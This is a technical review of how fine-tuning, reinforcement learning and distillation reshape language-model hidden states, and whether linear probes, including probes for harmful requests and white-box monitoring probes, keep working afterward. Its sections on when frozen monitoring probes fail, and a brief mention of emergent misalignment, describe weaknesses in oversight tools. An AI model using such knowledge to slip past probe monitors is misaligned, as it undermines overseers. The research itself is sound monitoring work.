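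Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt token by token, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the hidden state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. But it needs the hidden states at every position, while most probes read the state at only one. Recovering the prompt efficiently from the last state alone remains an open problem.

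In Shannon's sense, fine-tuning erases almost nothing that the prompt determines, but this barely supports the reparameterisation hypothesis. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about truth or grammar. An unlimited decoder can supply whatever the network hasn't learned, since it may contain an encyclopaedia or a table listing every prompt with its label.

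An invertible map between the two checkpoints is just as easy to construct. If each checkpoint maps different prompts to different hidden states, pairing the states prompt by prompt defines such a map. The same construction works for two unrelated models given the same prompts. The hypothesis is therefore nontrivial only if it restricts the map, for instance to affine maps, or restricts the decoder.

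Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". They are right in Shannon's sense, but a failed probe can still be informative. Sevetlidis gives the other possible reasons for failure: a weak probe, too few examples, or failed optimisation. Under the remaining two meanings of preservation, these apparent nuisances are things to measure.

### Information that a given family of probes can use

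An encrypted message can contain as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original text, however little computing power the eavesdropper has. But she can't use that information unless she has enough computing power to decrypt the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

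$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ assigns to the correct answer given $h$, and $f[\varnothing](Y)$ is the probability it assigns given no input. Usable information is how much $h$ lowers the best achievable log loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear regressions with a suitable fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals the target's variance multiplied by $R^2$, the share of that variance that the predictions account for.

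An invertible map can change usable information. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each equal to 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and the property is present when they have the same sign. A linear probe gets 0 bits out of 1, because neither coordinate correlates with the property. Replacing $(h_1, h_2)$ with $(h_1, h_1h_2)$ makes the second coordinate indicate the property directly, so a linear probe gets the full bit. This map is invertible on the four possible states, since applying it twice gives back the original. Fine-tuning could equally well apply the map in reverse and make the property unavailable to every linear probe without losing any Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high mutual information with low usable information.

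Computation can therefore create usable information, which explains how fine-tuning can improve a probe's score, as it did when Merchant and colleagues' parsing model became better at identifying phrases. Usable information is also far easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that for a suitably limited family, such as bounded linear predictors, the error in estimating usable information from $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

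Studies of fine-tuning usually use this meaning, with linear probes as the family. Li and colleagues use it when they say information is erased, and they acknowledge that it counts a distinction as lost if the distinction survives only in a nonlinear code.

### Probe families that can follow a change of coordinates

A badly chosen family of probes can make information seem erased when it isn't. Suppose a researcher keeps probes simple by letting each one read only one coordinate. The first coordinate is 1 or $-1$ according to the property, and the second is 1 or $-1$ at random. A probe on the first coordinate is always right. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees mixes the two coordinates equally, so each new coordinate is zero for half of the inputs, and the best single-coordinate probe has to guess on that half. The researcher would see accuracy fall from 100% to 75%, even though the rotation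 erased no information.

Lee and Kondor require a family of probes to be closed under the changes of coordinates in question. Single-coordinate probes fail this requirement because the compensated version of the first probe reads both new coordinates and is therefore outside the family. Lee and Kondor also ask which simple families are closed under every invertible affine map, where "simple" means that the family is a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. Apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

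A degree-2 probe adds squares and products of coordinates, so it would find the same-sign property that a linear probe cannot detect. It is also much larger. For hidden states of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe has 1,025 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has 525,825. Keeping only a few of the products would reduce the size but make the results depend on the choice of coordinates, because a 45-degree rotation turns the single product $h_1h_2$ into a difference of two squares. Lee and Kondor instead build the quadratic part from a few products of linear functions of the hidden state, a restriction that is preserved under any invertible linear map. They include all the lower-degree terms so that the family of probes is also closed under shifts. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, these probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) in Pythia models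 of several sizes. Fine-tuning that moved a property from a linear code into a quadratic one would therefore look like partial erasure to anyone using only linear probes.

### When a penalty looks like erasure

A linear probe can fail the closure condition because of how it is fitted. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights. Rotating the representation doesn't affect this penalty, because the length of $w$ stays the same, but stretching or shrinking it does. If fine-tuning shrinks a component to 0.03 of its size, the probe needs weights on that component about 33 times as large to make the same predictions, and the penalty on them grows about 1,100-fold.

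The effect is easy to calculate in one dimension. Let the target have variance 1, and let the hidden state be exactly $s$ times the target. Ridge regression then predicts the target multiplied by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, and its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{s^2+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, this is 0.9999 at $s=1$ and 0.16 at $s = 0.03$. Without the penalty it is 1 in both cases.

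Li and colleagues demonstrated the same failure on artificial hidden states that encoded a known set of probabilities. They multiplied the component that the reward ignores by 0.03 and adjusted the readout to compensate. The $R^2$ for recovering the information in that component stayed at 0.954 with ordinary least squares but fell to 0.139 with ridge regression. A researcher using only ridge regression would have concluded that most of the information was gone.

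They avoid the problem by whitening the hidden states, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance, and by fitting without a penalty. Whitening would also make a penalty fair, because after whitening, any two sets of states that differ by an invertible affine map differ only by a rotation. But whitening amplifies the noise in low-variance directions along with the signal, and a probe without a penalty overfits badly when labelled examples are scarce. In that case, it makes sense to report results with and without a penalty, because a property that only the unpenalised probe can recover has probably shrunk.

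### Random labels and text-only classifiers

A probe's score means little without a baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, trained probes to distinguish ten emotions, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. With shuffled training labels, the probe scored 10.6%, which shows that the procedure does not produce high scores when the labels are uninformative. With the correct labels, the best probe reached 63.6%. A classifier that saw only weighted word counts (TF-IDF, which gives common words less weight) reached 54.6%, so the hidden states added 9 points beyond word counts.

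*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a rule. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common class, and the result to report is its margin over the better of the two. This matters when comparing checkpoints. If fine-tuning lowered the emotion probe's score from 63.6% to 58%, the probe would lose about a tenth of its advantage over chance but more than 60% of its advantage over the word-count classifier.

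Matching probe scores before and after fine-tuning may show only that the representations still encode the words of the prompt, which the injectivity theorem practically guarantees. The best safeguard is a dataset in which the words alone don't reveal the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, which puts the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On XSTest, probes for harmful requests beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt looks harmful.

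### How many examples a probe needs

Probe scores also depend on how much data the probe is trained on. The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* scored 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320. If scores for two checkpoints differ by a few points, the property may be harder to learn from one but equally available in both with plenty of probe training data.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, found a pattern of this kind in 20 pairs of small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The two networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same batches in the same sequence. By the end, their accuracies differed by a quarter of a percentage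 point on average, although their hidden layers still differed measurably. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear probes to identify the digits:

| Labelled examples per digit | Mean difference in probe accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.005 | −0.031 to 2.041 |
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.072 to 1.088 |
| 100 | 0.288 | −0.094 to 0.669 |
| 500 | 0.090 | −0.064 to 0.244 |

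With 500 examples per digit, a statistical test indicated that the two training histories were equivalent to within half a point. With less data, the network that learned the low digits first seemed to have a small advantage, though only the interval for 50 examples excluded zero.

The experiment does not isolate the number of labels. Every probe trained for 20 passes through its data in batches of 128, which comes to about 40 updates with 25 examples per digit and about 800 with 500. The gap might have closed because of the extra updates. The networks were also tiny, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units, and digits are an easy task. The study is a useful illustration of how usable information can match while ease of recovery differs, but it is weak evidence about language models. (Li and colleagues found a related cost in transformers, where a new readout needed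 more training steps the less variance a distinction occupied.)

### A model that never learned the property

Chance accuracy is often too low a baseline, because a network can separate classes it was never trained on. A better baseline is a model retrained without the data in question. It is used in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then applied seven unlearning methods to make it forget one class. For the baseline, they retrained the network without that class. They froze each model and fitted a linear probe to images of all ten classes with their original labels. They then tried to make the models relearn the class by fine-tuning them on five of its images, and counted the epochs until accuracy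 on it reached 90%.

| Model | Own accuracy on the forgotten class | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | Epochs to relearn (successful runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | – |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.14% | 44–48 (7 of 10) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.02% | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.24% | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.24% | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.68% | none (0 of 3) |
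| POUR-P | 0% | 83.38% | – |

The retrained network was not trained on the class's CIFAR-10 images, yet a probe identified the class 45% of the time. Features learned from other images were evidently enough to recognise many of them. The networks had also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset. If we measured retention from the 10% expected by random guessing, the retrained model would seem to have kept 40% of the information about a class it was not trained on in CIFAR-10. If we instead set its score to zero and the original model's to 100%, POUR-P kept 72% and SCRUB about 2%. This baseline depends on the probe, which Yong and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs at a low learning rate. Training the probe for longer might raise all the scores.

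Researchers seldom have the resources to retrain a large language model so that it lacks the property they are studying. They can instead compare against a network with random weights, as Merchant and colleagues did, but this baseline is easier to beat because it lacks the related features that a trained network would have.

The relearning results do not match the ranking by probe accuracy. SSD and POUR-D have the same probe accuracy, but when POUR-D relearned the class, it took about half as long as SSD. Amnesiac has a higher probe accuracy than either and never relearned the class. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but its accuracy on the other nine classes fell to zero, so it may simply have been giving every image the same label. These comparisons are rough, with only three runs per method. Still, relearning changes the whole network, while a probe changes only the readout, so a class that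 is easy to recover by one method need not be easy to recover by the other.

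## A GRPO-trained model whose separating direction moved

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi examines whether a language model's direction for reasoning changes during reinforcement learning. The work grew out of *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models* (2025), which proposed that models have a single such direction. A model would reason through a problem when its hidden state lies far along this direction, and otherwise rely on what it has memorised. If that's right, a developer could extract the direction once, before reinforcement learning, and reward answers according to where they fall along it. At least one training method does this and keeps the direction fixed throughout.

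### Four hundred prompts and two checkpoints

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that another developer had trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. He took reasoning prompts from GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, and factual-recall prompts from two trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. He avoids calling the trivia prompts "memorisation" because a model can sometimes infer the answer to a trivia question.

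Maths problems tend to be longer than trivia questions. In a first attempt with MATH-500 and PopQA, a classifier given only the token count separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing prompts of almost equal length removed this confound but left only 20 prompts. Nabi therefore pooled all four datasets, removed duplicates, sorted the remaining 97,477 prompts into bins 10 tokens wide, and drew 200 prompts of each class with similar length distributions. Length alone then gave an AUROC of 0.66.

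He saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, after each of the 28 layers, in both checkpoints. At every layer he estimated the separating direction twice per checkpoint, once as the difference of class means and once as the weights of a logistic regression probe. He then took the cosine between the two checkpoints' directions. He also measured representation drift, which ignores the labels:

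$$\mathrm{drift}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(h^{\text{base}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{GRPO}}_\ell(x)\big)\big].$$

Drift is 0 if every hidden state points the same way as before, and 1 if the old and new states are at right angles on average.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between mean-difference directions | 0.453 on average, 0.173 at the lowest layer |
| Cosine between probe-weight directions | 0.445 on average, 0.173 at the lowest layer |
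| Representation drift | 0.241 on average, 0.013 at layer 1, 0.511 at layer 28 |
| AUROC of the best refitted probe | 1.00 before GRPO, 1.00 after |
| Accuracy of the best refitted probe | 99.75% before, 99.50% after |

A cosine of 0.453 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, and 0.173 to about 80. The two checkpoints' directions are nearly the same in the earliest layers, furthest apart around layer 15, and partly realigned after that. The drop in accuracy is one more mistake in 400 prompts.

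Nabi concludes that GRPO kept the information that distinguishes the two classes but changed its coordinates. He compares this to photographing a rigid object from two angles, and describes the change as a large rotation that differs from layer to layer.

He makes no causal claim, because a model can run the same computation on a rotated direction, and a direction that stays fixed may play no part in the computation. He didn't train the GRPO checkpoint himself and can't attribute the movement to any setting of the training run. He also doesn't say that methods with a fixed direction work badly, since a direction can usefully steer training early on even if it is out of date by the end. He recommends measuring the direction again after training, and perhaps re-estimating it repeatedly during training.

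### A score with little room to fall

The claim that the information survived depends on the AUROC of 1.00, which is the weakest part of the argument. A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 0.991 on the same prompts, so a probe that detected only vocabulary could score almost as well. The mean-difference direction alone scores about 0.992 at layer 1, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt.

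Even a nearly untrained network can score well on an easy distinction. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of training checkpoints of the open model OLMo, found that directions separating harmful prompts from benign ones had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more at the earliest checkpoints. The score had been expected to rise during training. If the prompts can be separated this well almost from the start of pretraining, a short GRPO run is unlikely to destroy that separation.

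The AUROC can also be perfect despite a large loss of separation. In the base model at layer 18, the two class means are 39.46 apart along the separating direction, and the classes hardly overlap. Nabi doesn't report this distance for the GRPO checkpoint. It could be much smaller relative to the spread within each class, and the AUROC would still be close to 1.

Nabi acknowledges the vocabulary problem and limits his claim to the two groups of prompts he studied. A harder test would match the wording as well, pairing a product people know by heart ("What is 12 times 12?") with one they have to work out ("What is 17 times 23?").

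### How well determined the directions are

To interpret an angle between two models, we need to know how much the direction varies within one model. In the base model, the mean-difference and probe-weight directions have an average cosine of 0.85, or about 32 degrees. They are closest at layer 1 (0.99) and furthest apart near layer 15, where Nabi puts the cosine at about 0.73 in one passage and above 0.75 in another. The cosine between checkpoints is also lowest near layer 15. Nabi notes that several directions can separate the classes perfectly in the middle layers, so the direction there may be poorly determined even in the base model.

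The relevant noise ceiling is the cosine between two estimates made by the same method, on the same model, from different samples of prompts. The figure of 0.85 isn't that ceiling because, as Marks and Tegmark explained, the two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Nabi didn't measure the ceiling, but for the difference of means we can estimate how much noise his result would need.

Suppose each class has $n$ prompts, the true difference of means is $\delta$, and a typical hidden state lies at a distance $s$ from its class mean. The squared error in the estimated difference averages $2s^2/n$, so two independent estimates have a cosine of roughly

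$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2s^2/n}.$$

With 200 prompts per class, noise alone would lower this to 0.453 only if $s$ were 11 times $\lVert\delta\rVert$, and to 0.173 only if it were 22 times $\lVert\delta\rVert$. Both checkpoints were also run on the same prompts, so their errors are probably similar, and the scatter would have to be wider still. When Tsatsos corrected his mean-difference cosines for noise by repeatedly splitting 450 prompts in half, none changed by more than 0.03. Sampling noise probably accounts for only a small part of the 63 degrees, but a similar check on Qwen3-0.6B would be easy to run and far more convincing than this estimate.

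Comparing probe weights is less reliable, and Tsatsos treats the cosine between separately trained probes only as a lower bound on how well the underlying directions agree. But Nabi's two methods give almost the same cosine between checkpoints. If arbitrary differences between probes had contributed much, the probe-weight cosine should have been clearly lower.

The choice of units is another source of doubt. Residual streams usually contain a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate a cosine. Consider a hidden state with one coordinate equal to 30 and the other 1,023 equal to 1. If fine-tuning changes only the large coordinate, setting it to zero, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.73, so drift is 0.27, which is more than Nabi's average.

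Nabi's formulas use unscaled coordinates. Tsatsos rescaled his coordinates by their standard deviations because, without rescaling, the cosine for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group of prompts he left out. His unscaled cosines were higher on average than his rescaled ones, so rescaling could either increase or reduce Nabi's angles.

### From a moved direction to a rotated space

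Even if we take the 63 degrees at face value, the experiment shows only that one direction moved, while the camera analogy requires the whole space to have turned together. Nabi didn't apply a frozen probe to the GRPO checkpoint or fit a map between the two sets of hidden states. He concedes that he can't distinguish a movement specific to this direction from a general change of basis without a comparison with directions unrelated to the task. In the distilled models that Tsatsos studied, unrelated directions turned about as far as the one he was interested in.

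Drift alone can't show that the separating direction changed, because adding the same vector to every hidden state would produce drift without changing the difference of class means. Nabi sees the drift and the moving direction as two views of one reorganisation, but they agree only in the lower half of the network. After layer 15 the directions start to realign, whereas drift is largest in the final layer.

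The uneven pattern across layers doesn't rule out a single rotation of the residual stream, since a rotation can turn some planes and leave others alone. The data Nabi saved are enough to test for one. For each checkpoint, the test subtracts the average hidden state at a given layer from the states there, then takes the dot product for every pair of prompts. A rotation, with or without a constant shift, would leave all 79,800 dot products the same between checkpoints. The test involves no fitting, so it can't overfit, as an affine map would with only 400 prompts.

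A frozen probe might also do better than the angle suggests. Projecting the new class means onto the old direction keeps a share of the gap between them equal to the cosine, which averages 0.453. Whether that's enough depends on how far apart the classes were, usually measured by $d'$, the distance between their mean scores in units of their spread. Suppose that $d'$ is 6 along the new direction, that both classes have bell-shaped scores, and that the spread is the same along the old direction. At the average cosine, the old direction would then have a $d'$ of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.97. At the worst layer, where the cosine is 0.173, the AUROC would be 0.77. A developer who kept using the old direction could therefore lose almost nothing at one layer and a great deal at another, and she would need to test the frozen probe at each layer to find out.

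### Which weights counted as the base

The comparison measures the effect of GRPO only if the GRPO run started from the weights that Nabi used as his base. According to the *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, the checkpoint's developer fine-tuned the Qwen3-0.6B release. The hosting company Featherless names the same starting point in *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025).

It's harder to tell which base model Nabi used for the comparison. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, publishes both Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has only been pretrained, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has also been post-trained. Both have 28 layers, and Nabi's description of his base as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation" could refer to either. If he loaded the pretraining-only weights, the 63-degree shift includes the effects of all of Alibaba's post-training as well as the GRPO run, and most of it might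 have nothing to do with GRPO.

Nabi probably loaded the right weights, though the evidence is indirect. Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, the page for an earlier checkpoint from his project, lists the ordinary Qwen3-0.6B as its base model. One line in the paper would be enough to confirm that he used the same weights here.

Tsatsos notes that the standard software for Qwen2 and Llama models returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation and all the others before it. Custom code that differs on a detail like this can produce different "layer 28" states from identical weights. Running both checkpoints through the same code would rule this out.

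### How far reinforcement learning moves hidden states

Two other bodies of evidence suggest that reinforcement learning usually changes a model much less than this. Tsatsos dropped reinforcement learning from his study of probes because a preliminary run showed so little change. In that run, he compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with checkpoints trained from them by reinforcement learning alone. The average cosine between old and new hidden states was 0.9998 or higher, and the mean-difference direction for harmful requests kept a cosine of at least 0.999. When he applied each base model's probe unchanged to the trained checkpoint, its AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

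| Comparison | Average cosine between old and new hidden states | Cosine between separating directions |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos, reinforcement learning | 0.9998 or higher | 0.999 or higher |
| Tsatsos, distillation | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Nabi, GRPO | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The GRPO run that Nabi studied appears to have moved hidden states further than DeepSeek's distillation did, although the distillation used 800,000 samples written by a different model and the GRPO run was modest by comparison. The run's final checkpoint is number 180, presumably a count of training steps, and the *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* reports an improvement on GSM8K from 56.33% to 60.65%. The official score for the starting model is 59.59%, so the gain depends partly on how one runs the test.

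The drift at the final layer is especially puzzling because the readout acts on that layer directly. A drift of 0.511 (roughly 61 degrees) should mean that the next-token probabilities changed a great deal, that the readout matrix changed too, or that the states moved along directions that barely affect the readout's output. GRPO may have taught the model to open its answers differently, which would show up at the position Nabi examined.

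Studies of weights agree with Tsatsos's preliminary run, though the evidence is less direct than it might seem. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

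A KL penalty toward the reference model made almost no difference. A GRPO run left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Whether the training text resembled the model's own output mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had generated left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference optimisation on text unlike its own output left less than 8% unchanged. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, so by this account it should change the model relatively little.

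Reinforcement learning appears to change few weights partly because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight that changes by 0.00005 is rounded back to its old value. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted unchanged weights with a test suited to this format and found 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate enough that small updates were no longer rounded away, most of the sparsity in the updates disappeared.

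They still found that reinforcement learning rotated the principal directions of the weight matrices, along which the matrices stretch inputs most, less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that updates from reinforcement learning were sparser and concentrated in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found them spread fairly evenly across layers. If updates do concentrate in the intermediate layers, that would fit the dip around layer 15.

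However, the number of changed weights doesn't determine how far hidden states move. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has just over a million entries. Changing only the 1,024 on its diagonal leaves 99.9% of the weights untouched but can alter every coordinate of the output by any amount. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse updates had nearly full rank, so they could act on almost every direction in a layer's input. A sparse update can therefore produce a large drift if the changes are big enough or add up across layers.

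Tsatsos warns against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from his checkpoints, and he kept less complete records of that preliminary run. His experiment also differs from Nabi's in ways that could matter. His models are at least ten times larger. He averaged hidden states over the last eight tokens of plain text, whereas Nabi used the hidden state of a single token at the end of a formatted prompt, where a change in how the model begins its answer would have the greatest effect.

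The choice of prompts may also matter. Nabi used 7,473 GSM8K problems, the same number as in the dataset's training split, so the model may have been trained with GRPO on some of the prompts he used to measure the effects of that training. None of these differences obviously explains a gap between 1 and 40 degrees of movement.

A mismatched base would easily explain the drift and is the simplest possibility to check. Anyone with the three sets of weights could run the 400 prompts through Qwen3-0.6B-Base, Qwen3-0.6B and the GRPO checkpoint with the same code, and measure the drift at each step. If nearly all of it occurs between the first two, Nabi has measured the effect of Alibaba's post-training. If the GRPO step alone gives 0.24, then a short reinforcement learning run can rearrange a small model's hidden states, and the near-perfect cosines in Tsatsos's preliminary run reflect the particular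 checkpoints he chose.

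## Applying a base model's probe to its successors

Nabi's refitted probes could still separate the two classes of prompt after GRPO, but he didn't check whether a probe trained before GRPO would still have worked. This matters to anyone who monitors a model with a probe and then updates the model. Tsatsos tested this on eight successors of four base models. The base models' probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, even though the separating direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

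### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights $w$ and offset $c$ from the old checkpoint. If fine-tuning has applied an affine map to the hidden states, the probe gives a new state the score

$$w^\top h_{\text{new}} + c = (G^\top w)^\top h_{\text{old}} + (c + w^\top b).$$

Applying the old probe to the new model is therefore equivalent to applying a probe with weights $G^\top w$ to the old model. The old probe still works if those weights also happen to separate the classes, so it tests only whether one particular rule still applies. A refitted probe tests whether any linear rule applies, because it can take any weights. These include the compensated weights $G^{-\top}w$, so with enough data a refitted probe works after any invertible affine map.

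A researcher who runs both gets one of four results:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property is still readable, and any change of coordinates was harmless to the old weights |
| Fails | Works | The property is still readable, but only with different weights |
| Fails | Fails | No linear probe reads the property any more: it has gone, or survives only in a nonlinear code |
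| Works | Fails | Something went wrong with the refitting |

The reparameterisation hypothesis is most useful when the frozen probe fails and the refitted one works, because it explains the failure without assuming that information was lost. But this result confirms only that the property is readable, not that a single affine map relates all the states. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports the same result for separately trained models. A transferred probe for correct maths answers had an AUROC of 0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.785 for a probe trained on that model.

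A frozen probe should never beat a refitted one by much, because it is one of the linear probes that refitting could have produced. If it does, the refitted probe probably had too little training data, too strong a regularisation penalty, or training examples that differed from the test examples.

Many results fall between these cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that pair several names with tasks, and trained a probe to read the task paired with one of the names. Over a GRPO run that rewarded correct code, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probe lost about half as much accuracy as the frozen one, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing that half to erased information and the rest to a change of coordinates. A refitted probe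 can do worse simply because the property has become harder to learn from the same number of examples. They also report a refitted probe with no detectable trend during GRPO training on code, so the fall to 0.792 may depend on the set-up.

Comparing the two probes also helps show whether training changed what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrow harmful data had made it misbehave broadly. They scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. With a probe refitted to each model, scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The original and refitted probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58, so a frozen probe alone would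 have left it unclear whether the statements' representations or the probe's axis had moved. The original model's probe gave an equal or larger rise, so the refitting can't have produced the effect.

### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos started from four base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors. DeepSeek made the distilled successor by supervised fine-tuning on text from its reasoning model R1, and the base model's developer released the instruction-tuned successor as a chat model.

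He trained logistic regression probes to tell the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest from the 250 safe ones. To test each probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, he sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts written to match it. He held out each group in turn for testing and used only the other seven to train the probe and choose the layer. The probes rescale every coordinate by its mean and standard deviation before applying their weights, and the frozen probes kept the base model's means and standard deviations as well as its probe's weights.

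The results below are AUROCs averaged over the eight groups. The angles are between the base model's and the successor's mean-difference directions.

| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: frozen / refitted | Angle | Instruction-tuned: frozen / refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
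| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving a frozen probe from the base model to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. In a second test, Tsatsos trained the probes on all 450 XSTest prompts and applied them to OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The base models' AUROCs were lower on OR-Bench (0.669 to 0.840), and moving the probes to a successor changed them by between −0.015 and +0.053.

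These changes understate what the frozen probes lost. On XSTest, refitted probes outperformed frozen ones on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. The classes were somewhat easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, which roughly offset the poorer fit of the old weights. On OR-Bench, refitting would have raised the AUROC for the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B from about 0.755 to 0.815. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the frozen probe scored higher, at about 0.763 against 0.735 for the refitted one. Both probes were trained on XSTest, so the refitted one may have picked up more of that dataset's peculiarities.

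Tsatsos finds no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC. That seems too strong for XSTest, where his eight angles and eight changes have a correlation of −0.78. Larger rotations tended to come with slightly worse transfer, as one would expect. The correlation is weaker on OR-Bench (−0.37), and eight points from four families are weak evidence. Still, he is right that the angle is a poor guide in practice, because even the largest rotations barely reduced AUROC.

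He also asked whether distillation had turned the direction for harmful requests more than other directions. For comparison, he built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. One came from each of the 35 ways of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three separated long prompts from short ones, prompts that open with "How" from the rest, and prompts with a capital letter after the first word from those without. The direction for harmful requests turned slightly more than all 35 split directions in three of the four families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine, and the direction for prompt length turned further than the direction for harmful requests in every family.

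Distillation seems to have turned many directions by about the same amount. The evidence is weaker than 38 independent controls would provide, though, because the 35 splits all compare the same eight group averages. Eight averages allow at most seven independent comparisons, so the controls cover about ten dimensions of a space with thousands.

### How much separation a rotation removes

We can calculate how much a rotation should harm a frozen probe. Suppose that the probe's scores follow a bell curve in each class, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the two means are $d'\sigma$ apart. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because the variances add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is greater than zero, so

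$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

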